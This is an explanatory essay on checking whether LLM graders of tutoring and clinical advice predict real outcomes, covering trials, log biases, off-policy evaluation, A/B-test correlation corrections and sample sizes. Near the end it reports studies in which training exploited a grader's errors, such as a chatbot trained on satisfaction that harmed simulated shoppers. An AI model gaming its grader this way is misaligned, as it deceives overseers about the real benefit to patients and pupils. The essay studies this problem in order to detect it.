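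*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message that the LearnLM model drafted and approved 76.4% with at most two characters changed. Pupils tutored by LearnLM did at least as well as those tutored by humans on every learning outcome in the trial. These results are encouraging for LearnLM, but they don't test how well the tutors judged its drafts. When a tutor rewrote a draft, pupils never saw the model's version, so nobody knows whether the original would have taught them less.

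Northcutt and colleagues' study comes closest to a direct test. Participants first took an unaided test with questions like those on the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and took a second test. The AI tutors raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did. Separately, 51 expert tutors used a rubric to compare pairs of lesson plans and practice problems by different AI tutors.

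The experts' ratings clearly distinguished most pairs of AI tutors, but the learning gains did not. Among the 12 AI tutors that taught both mathematics and verbal reasoning, average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points, with no significant differences between tutors (p = 0.755). The experts rated Anthropic's Opus models particularly highly, but the three versions in the study ranked first, sixth and tenth of the 12 on learning.

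Each tutor's average gain has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so sampling error alone would give the 12 averages a standard deviation of about 1.2, close to the observed 1.3. Even scores that exactly matched the tutors' true effects would have an expected correlation of only about 0.4 with these averages, so the result above doesn't mean the rubric failed.

Comparing individual lesson plans would use the data better. Each AI tutor wrote its plan from the first test, before the student typed anything, so the student's behaviour in the lesson could not have influenced it. An analyst could apply the within-prompt test to the plans, with the student's second test as the outcome. If the data that Northcutt and colleagues released include the plans, the 2,139 AI sessions would be enough to detect a gain of about 1 point for each standard deviation of the plan's score. But the second test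 came right after the lesson, so the result would not show whether the learning lasts.

### What logs reveal about tutors' moves

Without a trial, researchers look for tutor moves that correlate with success. Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained the language model Llama 3 to predict whether a conversation would succeed. For 2,318 posts from AlgebraNation, a mathematics forum, success meant that the replies resolved the student's question. The model was correct 81.0% of the time when given both the text and labels for the tutors' moves, and 75.6% when given only the text. A simpler model given only the move labels reached 78.0%.

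On the forum, explaining, giving instructions and confirming right answers had the strongest positive links with success. In MathDial, a set of 2,484 tutoring dialogues, success was negatively linked with telling the student what to do and positively linked with asking probing questions. A rubric based on the forum would therefore reward explanation, while one based on MathDial would penalise telling students what to do. The results may differ because the two sources measure different outcomes, and an explanation is often what resolves a forum question. They may also differ because a language model played the student in every MathDial dialogue.

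Student success probably leads to confirmation rather than the reverse, since a tutor can confirm an answer only after the student gets it right. Wang and colleagues include affirming a correct attempt among their high-quality strategies. A rubric that credits this will score tutors higher when their students are more able.

In *Brief but Impactful*, Borchers, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied short visits by human tutors to pupils using mathematics software. The data cover 191 pupils and 2,075 hours. Pupils completed more steps per minute during and after a visit, with diminishing returns for longer visits. Concrete, step-by-step help was associated with the largest increases.

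The effect of tutor visits is hard to judge because of how pupils were chosen for them. The program told tutors to prioritize pupils who were idle or making little progress, and pupils could also raise a virtual hand. Idle pupils often start working again without a visit, which makes visits look effective. Pupils who raise a hand may be unusually motivated. The statistical model accounts for lasting differences between pupils, but not for these minute-to-minute changes.

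The analysis also left out about a quarter of visits, those where the pupil did nothing in the software within a minute of the tutor speaking. This favors visits to pupils who were already active, though the results held up with a five-minute limit. The number of steps completed is also a weak measure of learning. The software gives hints until the pupil solves each step, so a tutor who dictates answers would also raise that number.

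Tutors adapt after every reply, which creates a less obvious problem in measuring the effect of a single hint. Suppose a system randomly sends either a clear or a vague first hint, and 60% of pupils solve the problem after the clear one and 40% after the vague one. Those who solve it have an 80% chance of passing a later test. The others get a second hint, which raises their chance from 40% to 50%. The pass rate is then 68% after a clear first hint and 62% after a vague one, so the clear hint adds 6 percentage points.

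Among pupils grouped by number of hints, 80% pass after one hint and 50% after two. The second hint therefore seems very harmful, although it helps everyone who gets it. Comparing clear and vague first hints only among pupils who had the same number of hints makes the clear hint's 6-point benefit disappear, because the clear hint worked by making a second one unnecessary. The correct method is to treat each hint as a separate decision and adjust only for what happened before it.

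### Predicting how a new tutor would do

Off-policy evaluation has to account for the same sequence of decisions. Suppose a system tosses a coin after each mistake to decide whether to ask a question or give a hint, and the developer wants to know what would happen if it always asked a question. In a session with ten mistakes, the chance that the system asked a question every time is 1 in 1,024. If a log had 4,136 sessions, like Tutor CoPilot's, and each session had ten mistakes, only about four sessions would match the new policy, each with a weight of 1,024.

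Per-step weights make estimates of quick outcomes more precise. For the pupil's answer after the third mistake, only three decisions count, so the weight is 8. A later test comes after all ten decisions, so its weight is still 1,024. The log can therefore give a fairly precise estimate for the next answer but almost no useful estimate for the later test, which is the outcome that matters most.

Randomising fewer but larger decisions avoids this. Demszky and colleagues assigned each tutor to one of four types of feedback for a whole four-week course, with probabilities of one third, one third, one sixth and one sixth. No weight exceeds 6 for a policy that matches the feedback type to the tutor. They report that researchers had already used the data for a similar offline evaluation.

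A developer can also fit a model of how students learn and try the new tutor on simulated students. This avoids large weights, but the result may depend on an assumption that the log cannot check. For simplicity, this example treats the newer Berkeley tutor's percentages as the chance that an edit is correct. Over ten problems, students would make about 7.9 correct edits if the tutor always revealed the answer and 5.3 if it never did. If the model assumes that students learn equally from every correct edit, the simulation will favor always revealing the answer.

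Suppose instead that students copy 70% of the revealed answers and learn nothing from copying. Revealing the answer then leads to only 2.4 edits that teach anything, and it loses. Both simulations match the logged edits equally well, because the log contains no later test. A developer should try several plausible models of learning and distrust a policy that wins under only one. Using language models as simulated pupils adds another problem, because there is evidence that they don't behave much like students. Ikram and colleagues cited such evidence when they chose not to use GPT-4o to predict student outcomes.

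### Two hints for the same mistake

A service that controls its own tutor can avoid most of these problems by randomising individual hints. Suppose a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The tutor's model generates two hints from the same prompt: "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2?" and "Change both fractions to sixths, then add." A check confirms that both are mathematically sound, and the grader scores them 8 and 6. The service tosses a coin to choose which to send, and logs both hints, both scores and the result.

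The pupil finishes the problem, then tries a similar one with no help available. Two weeks later, the class takes a test that includes this kind of problem. Each hint had a 50% chance of being shown, whatever the pupil's ability or mood, so the analyst can compare pupils who got the higher-scored hint with those who got the lower-scored one, leaving out pairs with equal scores. Here are invented results for 3,200 pupils, half in each group, with one randomised hint each.

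| Outcome | Higher-scored hint | Lower-scored hint | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the original mistake | 78% | 66% | +12 points (9 to 15) |
| Solves the next problem without help | 52% | 51% | +1 point (−2 to 4) |
| Solves such a problem two weeks later | 41% | 46% | −5 points (−8 to −2) |

This grader predicts which hint will fix the mistake, but the hints it scores higher leave pupils worse off two weeks later. A service that checked only whether pupils corrected their mistakes would have approved it. The analyst could then separate the pairs in which one hint gives away the answer from those in which neither does. If the harm occurs only in the first group, adding a criterion against revealing answers may be enough to fix the rubric.

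When the gap between the two scores varies, the analyst can estimate the effect per point. Let Dᵢ be the score of the hint that pupil i received minus the score of the other hint. The slope is

$$\hat b = \frac{2\sum_i D_i Y_i}{\sum_i D_i^2}$$

This is the within-prompt test for a choice between two known hints. If their scores always differ by 2 rubric points, the 5-point loss in the table is 2.5 points per rubric point. Always sending the better-scored hint, instead of choosing at random, would change the result by half the difference in the table, because a random choice already picks that hint half the time.

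One hint will probably have a much smaller effect on a test two weeks later than the effect assumed in the table. With 3,200 pupils, the design has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. Detecting a difference of half a point with the same probability would require over 300,000 pupils. The service can instead randomize each pupil once for a whole topic, so that the pupil always gets the higher-scored hint or always gets the lower-scored one. If a pupil needs eight hints and their effects add up to 4 points, about 4,900 pupils are enough. The analysis needs no large weights, because each pupil is randomized only once.

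The later test should take place in class, because pupils who found the topic hard may skip a voluntary one. The log should also record any extra teaching before the test. If a teacher helps pupils who are behind to catch up, the difference between the groups will shrink, and the test will measure the combined effect of the hints and the extra help.

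## Testing the grader against randomised experiments

Randomising hints produces new evidence, but many services already have some from past A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users got one version of an assistant and the rest got another. The records contain advice from both versions and the outcomes that followed, so a grader can score that advice years later. If the grader is any good at choosing between versions, the versions it scores higher should tend to have better outcomes.

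### One point per experiment

For each past experiment, the analyst calculates the difference between the new version and the old one in average score (τ_S) and in average outcome (τ_Y). The analyst then plots each experiment as one point and checks whether the points slope upwards. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) calls this relationship trial-level surrogacy and proves that Prentice's condition neither implies it nor follows from it. The score may account for the whole effect on the outcome within every experiment, but if a higher score improves outcomes in some experiments and worsens them in others, it can't usefully predict the outcome of the next one.

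To test a grader, both arms of an experiment must contain advice that it can score. The Kenyan trial and the Tutor CoPilot study compared a tool with no tool, so neither provides a difference in scores to compare with the difference in outcomes. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) has the same limit, because its five-week test compared viewers who saw explanations from a judge-aligned system with viewers who saw none. The explanations raised viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2%, which is evidence that explanations help but not that the judge scores them accurately.

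The experiments also have to test the same kind of change. Suppose small prompt edits tend to lower both scores and outcomes a little, while new models tend to raise both. The pooled points will slope upwards even if scores don't predict outcomes within either group. Schultzberg constructs a case where the squared correlation is 0 in each of two groups but 0.81 when they are pooled.

### Why the plain correlation misleads

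Measured differences between arms are partly due to chance, and if the scores and outcomes come from the same people, chance shifts both in the same direction. Suppose a clinic network runs experiments with 1,000 patients per arm. Half the cases are mild, and the grader gives 8 to replies about mild cases and 4 to replies about severe ones. 90% of patients with mild cases recover, compared with 50% of those with severe cases. One arm will usually get a few more mild cases by luck, which gives it a higher average score and more recoveries. Even if every experiment compared two identical assistants, the differences in score and recovery would have a correlation of 0.44 across experiments, the same as among individual patients. Running larger experiments, or more of them, would not reduce this correlation.

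Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, derive the correction that they use at Netflix. If n is the number of people in an experiment with two equal arms, and ω is the covariance of score and outcome among people in the same arm, then

$$\text{Cov}(\hat\tau_S, \hat\tau_Y) = \text{Cov}(\tau_S, \tau_Y) + \frac{4}{n}\,\omega$$

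The hats mark measured differences. The analyst estimates ω from individual records, subtracts the last term, and corrects the two variances in the same way. In the clinic example ω is 0.4, so the last term is 0.0008. The observed figures in this table are invented.

| | Observed across experiments | Due to sampling error | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0.0003 | 0.0008 | −0.0005 |
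| Variance of score differences | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Variance of recovery differences | 0.00052 | 0.00042 | 0.00010 |
| Correlation | +0.10 | +0.44 | −0.50 |

The plain correlation suggests a weak but useful grader. In fact, the changes that raised scores tended to reduce recovery.

The formula assumes that ω is the same in every experiment. When it isn't, Bibaut and colleagues use a jackknife, which multiplies each person's contribution by an estimate from everyone else in the experiment, so that no one's random variation affects both factors. In 96 comparisons at Netflix, shrinking each experiment from 15 million people to one million made the slope between a short-term and a long-term metric about 50% steeper. Subtraction reduced the bias in the covariance by a median of about 63%.

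An analyst can avoid the shared error by having both versions answer a separate set of prompts and scoring those answers. The remaining noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's running example, a true squared correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.24. Subtracting the noise from the variances corrects this too.

A ranking on separate, fixed prompts may not match the result of a live test, because users write different prompts when the model changes (*When Both Sides Adapt*, 2026). For example, clinicians might type shorter notes once an assistant starts asking follow-up questions. To include such changes without the same sampling error affecting both scores and outcomes, the analyst can randomly split each experiment's participants, then calculate the difference in score from one half and the difference in outcome from the other.

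Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, used this split to rank 69 candidate metrics by how well they tracked profit in 262 experiments at the retailer Zalando, and found evidence against subtraction. In simulations modelled on those experiments, uncorrected correlations put 81.7% of pairs of metrics in the right order, while the most thorough correction put only 64.3% in the right order. The metrics that tracked profit best also tended to share the most error with it, so subtraction narrowed the gaps between good and bad metrics without reducing the noise in the estimates.

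A team choosing among several graders might therefore do better without the full correction, but only if the same pattern holds for graders. It may not, because a grader that merely scores mild cases higher shares a lot of error with recovery but is useless for choosing advice. The corrected figure is the relevant one for deciding whether a single grader works at all.

Noise also affects how useful a good grader is in the next experiment. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, a study of 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome:

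$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}} / \sigma^2_{\text{true}}}}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects, and the fraction compares the noise in the proxy's measured effect with the real variation in that effect. Suppose an expensive grader has a ρ of 0.8, but the team can afford so few scores that the noise equals the real variation. The grader's quality is then 0.57. A cheap grader with a ρ of 0.6 and a tenth of that relative noise also has a quality of 0.57.

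### Graders and A/B tests in practice

In 2026, Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommended running graders on data from finished A/B tests and checking whether the version with the better score had also done better with users. Only about 12% of Spotify's tests lead to a released improvement, and teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because some secondary metric, such as session length or crash rate, got worse. According to Spotify, no offline evaluation had flagged those problems. The account gives no figures for how often graders and outcomes agreed. Scoring the test data itself also creates the shared error described above, so a team that does this needs to use the split or the subtraction.

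Published agreement figures vary widely. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had a language model predict the winners of 330 real A/B tests from screenshots of web pages. Cohen's kappa between the predictions and the results was 0.14 overall and 0.11 on the tests with a statistically significant winner, where the interval included zero. Differently configured judges agreed with each other far more (0.74 to 0.88) than with the results (about 0.2). The paper comes from a company that sells such evaluations, which makes the poor result more believable. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language model's overall scores for business strategies correlated at 0.67 with the strategies' results in online tests. Neither study concerns advice to patients or pupils, so a team working in health or education has to measure its own grader.

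Schultzberg turns the corrected relationship into a rule for deciding whether to release a change, drop it, or run an experiment. In his invented example, a team has run 200 past experiments on a customer-support assistant and accepts a 10% risk of error. It releases changes that raise the share of replies the grader passes by at least 2.94 percentage points and drops those that lower it by more than 3.02. About 80% of changes still need an experiment. When applied to 183 real tests of news headlines, the rule led to an experiment in every case. The grader had rated how informative the headlines were, the outcome was clicks, and the corrected squared correlation was 0.02.

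The rule needs more past experiments than most clinics or schools have. In simulations with a 5% target for the share of wrongly released changes, the share exceeded the target in 20% of runs with 100 past experiments and in 6% of runs with 400.

A simpler test is to estimate what the average outcome would have been if the service had always launched the version the grader scored higher. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) choose the version using some of an experiment's participants and measure its result on the others. If the same participants were used for both, a version that won partly by luck would look better than it is. Netflix used this method to estimate that a new decision rule would have improved its main metric by 33% more in total over 123 past tests, and the company adopted the rule. Provenzano shows that using the same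 customers to make the decision and measure its payoff raised one method's apparent reward from 0.249 to 0.562.

### Predicting a result before reading it

Experiments can also test the off-policy estimates a team makes from its logs. Before anyone sees the experiment's result, the team writes down the estimated effect, its interval, the outcome and the population. It then compares this prediction with the result.

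Suppose the log predicts that a new assistant will lower treatment failures by 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3, and the experiment finds a fall of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.18. The gap is 0.4 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.18^2} = 0.35$$

The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.3 to 1.1, so we can learn little from one experiment. Ten such comparisons, each with its own log, would reduce the margin of error from 0.7 to 0.2 points. Schultzberg suggests plotting results against predictions and fitting a line. The line should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope of 0.5 would mean real effects are half as large as the predictions.

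A team can practise predicting a new version's results on an old randomised experiment. A colleague hides the outcomes of the users who got the new version, and the analyst predicts them using only the old version's records. This requires overlap, meaning that the old version must have had some chance of giving any advice the new version gives. The exercise therefore works for best-of-4 selection or for advice sorted into common actions, but rarely for whole replies from a new model.

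An estimator that ranks systems well on one outcome can rank them badly on another. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) compared two off-policy estimators on six recommendation systems. Their rankings had correlations of 0.80 and 1.00 with the reference ranking for accuracy, but −0.40 and −0.20 for diversity, because the logs contained mostly popular items. The reference was also an offline measure, so the real errors could be larger or smaller.

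### Randomising during normal use

A clinic with six past experiments cannot estimate a correlation across them, but it can randomise individual replies. The assistant writes four candidate replies, and a check removes any that break the clinicians' rules. The service then sends the highest-scoring remaining reply with probability 70% and splits the other 30% equally among the rest. If three replies remain, the probabilities are 70%, 15% and 15%. The log stores the candidates, their scores, the probabilities and the draw.

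If another reply is sent 30% of the time, comparing the top reply with the others takes only 19% more cases than an even split would. If the top reply prevents 2 more failures per 1,000 patients than the others, this leads to only 0.6 more failures per 1,000 patients than always sending the top reply.

Clinicians or teachers should decide beforehand which differences between replies the draw may cover and which cases to exclude. They might allow a different order of steps, or a choice between two accepted treatments, but exclude infants and anyone with danger signs. The check has to run before the draw. If only one reply passes, the service sends it and analysts omit the case. If a clinician rejects the drawn reply and asks for another, analysts must still count the case under the first one.

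Randomising between two wordings of the same recommendation raises few ethical concerns. Giving patients different treatments to learn which works, or withholding a hint that a teacher considers necessary, is much closer to a clinical or educational trial. The team should take such a plan to an ethics committee before the experiment starts, and ask whether patients or parents must consent and who has the authority to stop the randomisation.

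### How many people an experiment needs

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the number of people per arm for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect) at the usual 5% level is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

If better advice lowers treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial needs about 10,800 people per arm to detect the difference. If the service randomises clinicians instead of patients, that number grows by the same factor as the variance of clustered records. With 100 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01 between the outcomes of patients who share a clinician, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99.

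| Outcome and change | Per arm, patients randomised | Per arm, clinicians randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 21,500 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,100 | 145,600 |
| Still unwell on day 3, 20% to 15% | 900 | 1,800 |

Adding patients per clinician soon stops helping. With the same correlation, the experiment needs more than 108 clinicians in each arm to reach 80% power, however many patients they see, so a study with about 100 clinicians in total would fall short even if it ran for years. Randomising replies within each clinician's caseload avoids most of this problem, because each clinician contributes to both arms. Clinicians can still apply what they learn from one patient to the next, which can make the difference between arms look smaller.

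The last row shows that detecting the same proportional fall, a quarter, takes a twelfth as many people when the outcome is frequent. But being unwell on day 3 is a surrogate for failure by day 14, and advice that speeds up recovery from ordinary coughs may do nothing for the few children who develop pneumonia. A reasonable plan is to choose the sample size for the frequent outcome and keep counting the rare one across successive experiments.

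### When logs are enough

The best argument for logs is that they are available now and can include harms too rare for a trial to detect. A trial that takes a year may report on an assistant that the developer has already replaced. If advice causes a serious injury in 1 case in 10,000, a trial arm of 10,800 people has a one-in-three chance of containing no such injuries. A log of a million cases would contain about 100, and clinicians could read each one to look for a pattern.

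The argument for trials is that hidden confounding doesn't shrink as the log grows. A hidden cause that is 5 percentage points more common with one kind of advice, and raises the risk of failure by 10 points, creates a 0.5-point difference in failure rates, as large as the effect in the first row of the table. Frauen and colleagues similarly argue that scoring more examples with a biased grader only gives a more precise wrong answer. The effects of advice are often small, so even weak confounding can change the conclusion.

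Whether logged data is enough to test the grader depends on how the advice was chosen. If a model sampled the advice and the log contains the full prompt, the team can use the log to test whether sending a higher-scoring reply helps. Logs are also enough for flagging risky cases and finding rare harms for people to investigate. If people wrote or picked the advice, or if the new system gives advice that isn't in the log, the team needs a randomised trial before it relies on the grader.

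### Results that justify each use

A grader may be good enough for one use but not for another, as Landesberg's comparison of overall and within-prompt agreement showed. The team should decide how small an effect still matters before looking at the results.

| Pattern of results | Decision |
|---|---|
| Scores predict outcomes in new records, but nobody has tested whether higher-scoring advice causes better ones | Use for monitoring only |
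| Corrected differences in score predict differences in outcome, including in held-out experiments of the same kind | Use to compare systems of that kind, and run an experiment when scores are close |
| In randomised draws for the same case, higher-scoring replies lead to better outcomes | Use to choose among a few replies from that model |
| The same, and a lightly trained model improves outcomes in an experiment without more serious harms | Train on the score in small steps, with a new experiment after each |
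| Scores order systems correctly, but forecasts are too high or too low, overall or for one group | Recalibrate, and repeat the transport test |
| Early outcomes improve with the score and later ones get worse | Stop selecting and training on the score, and revise the rubric |
| The interval for the effect includes both zero and a worthwhile benefit | Collect more data before extending the grader's use |
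| The interval excludes any worthwhile benefit, or the relationship is negative | Retire the grader for that use |

Any verdict on the grader applies only to the version the team tested. *Dear Algo* (2026) argues that validation applies to the whole instrument, including the model version, prompt, rubric, scale and threshold.

### Testing again after training

Training a model on a score changes how much a higher score improves outcomes. Suppose that in past experiments, half of each gain in score came from better content and half from better presentation. Each point from content raised recovery by 4 percentage points, and points from presentation had no effect, so a 1-point gain in score went with 2 more recoveries per 100 patients. A developer then trains a model on the score and raises its score by 3 points. If 90% of that gain comes from presentation because it is easier to improve, recovery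 increases by 1.2 percentage points, not the 6 we would predict from the past experiments. In Schultzberg's terms, the change made by training no longer comes from the same population as the past changes.

Experiments have produced worse results than this. In 2025, Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on satisfaction, and it left its simulated shoppers worse off. In 2026, Dandapanthula and colleagues found that training still exploited a judge's errors after they had corrected the judge with expert labels. Both studies show that training can exploit a grader, but neither measured real people's outcomes, so they don't show how often this happens in a clinic or school.

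An example from a commercial product shows how to run the repeat test and how hard the results can be to interpret. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that suggests code edits. Microsoft trained it in two phases with a pass-or-fail reward from a language model, and ran A/B tests after each phase. After the first phase, suggestions appeared 6.77% faster, but the number that users accepted or dismissed did not change significantly. After the second, users dismissed 10.06% fewer suggestions, but this was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

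Microsoft had also changed how the editor displayed suggestions in the second phase. In a separate comparison with the model held fixed, one display change alone reduced dismissals by 22.40%. Training on the grader may therefore have contributed nothing to the improvement. A test of the grader needs two arms that differ only in whether the model had the extra training.

A team that releases changes on scores alone also stops learning whether the scores still work. Schultzberg proves that data from the remaining experiments cannot reveal a failure among the changes released without an experiment. He proposes picking some of those changes at random and running experiments on them anyway. A team that releases 20 changes a year on scores alone and tests one in five of them gets only four new results a year, so a grader that has stopped working could go unnoticed for several years.
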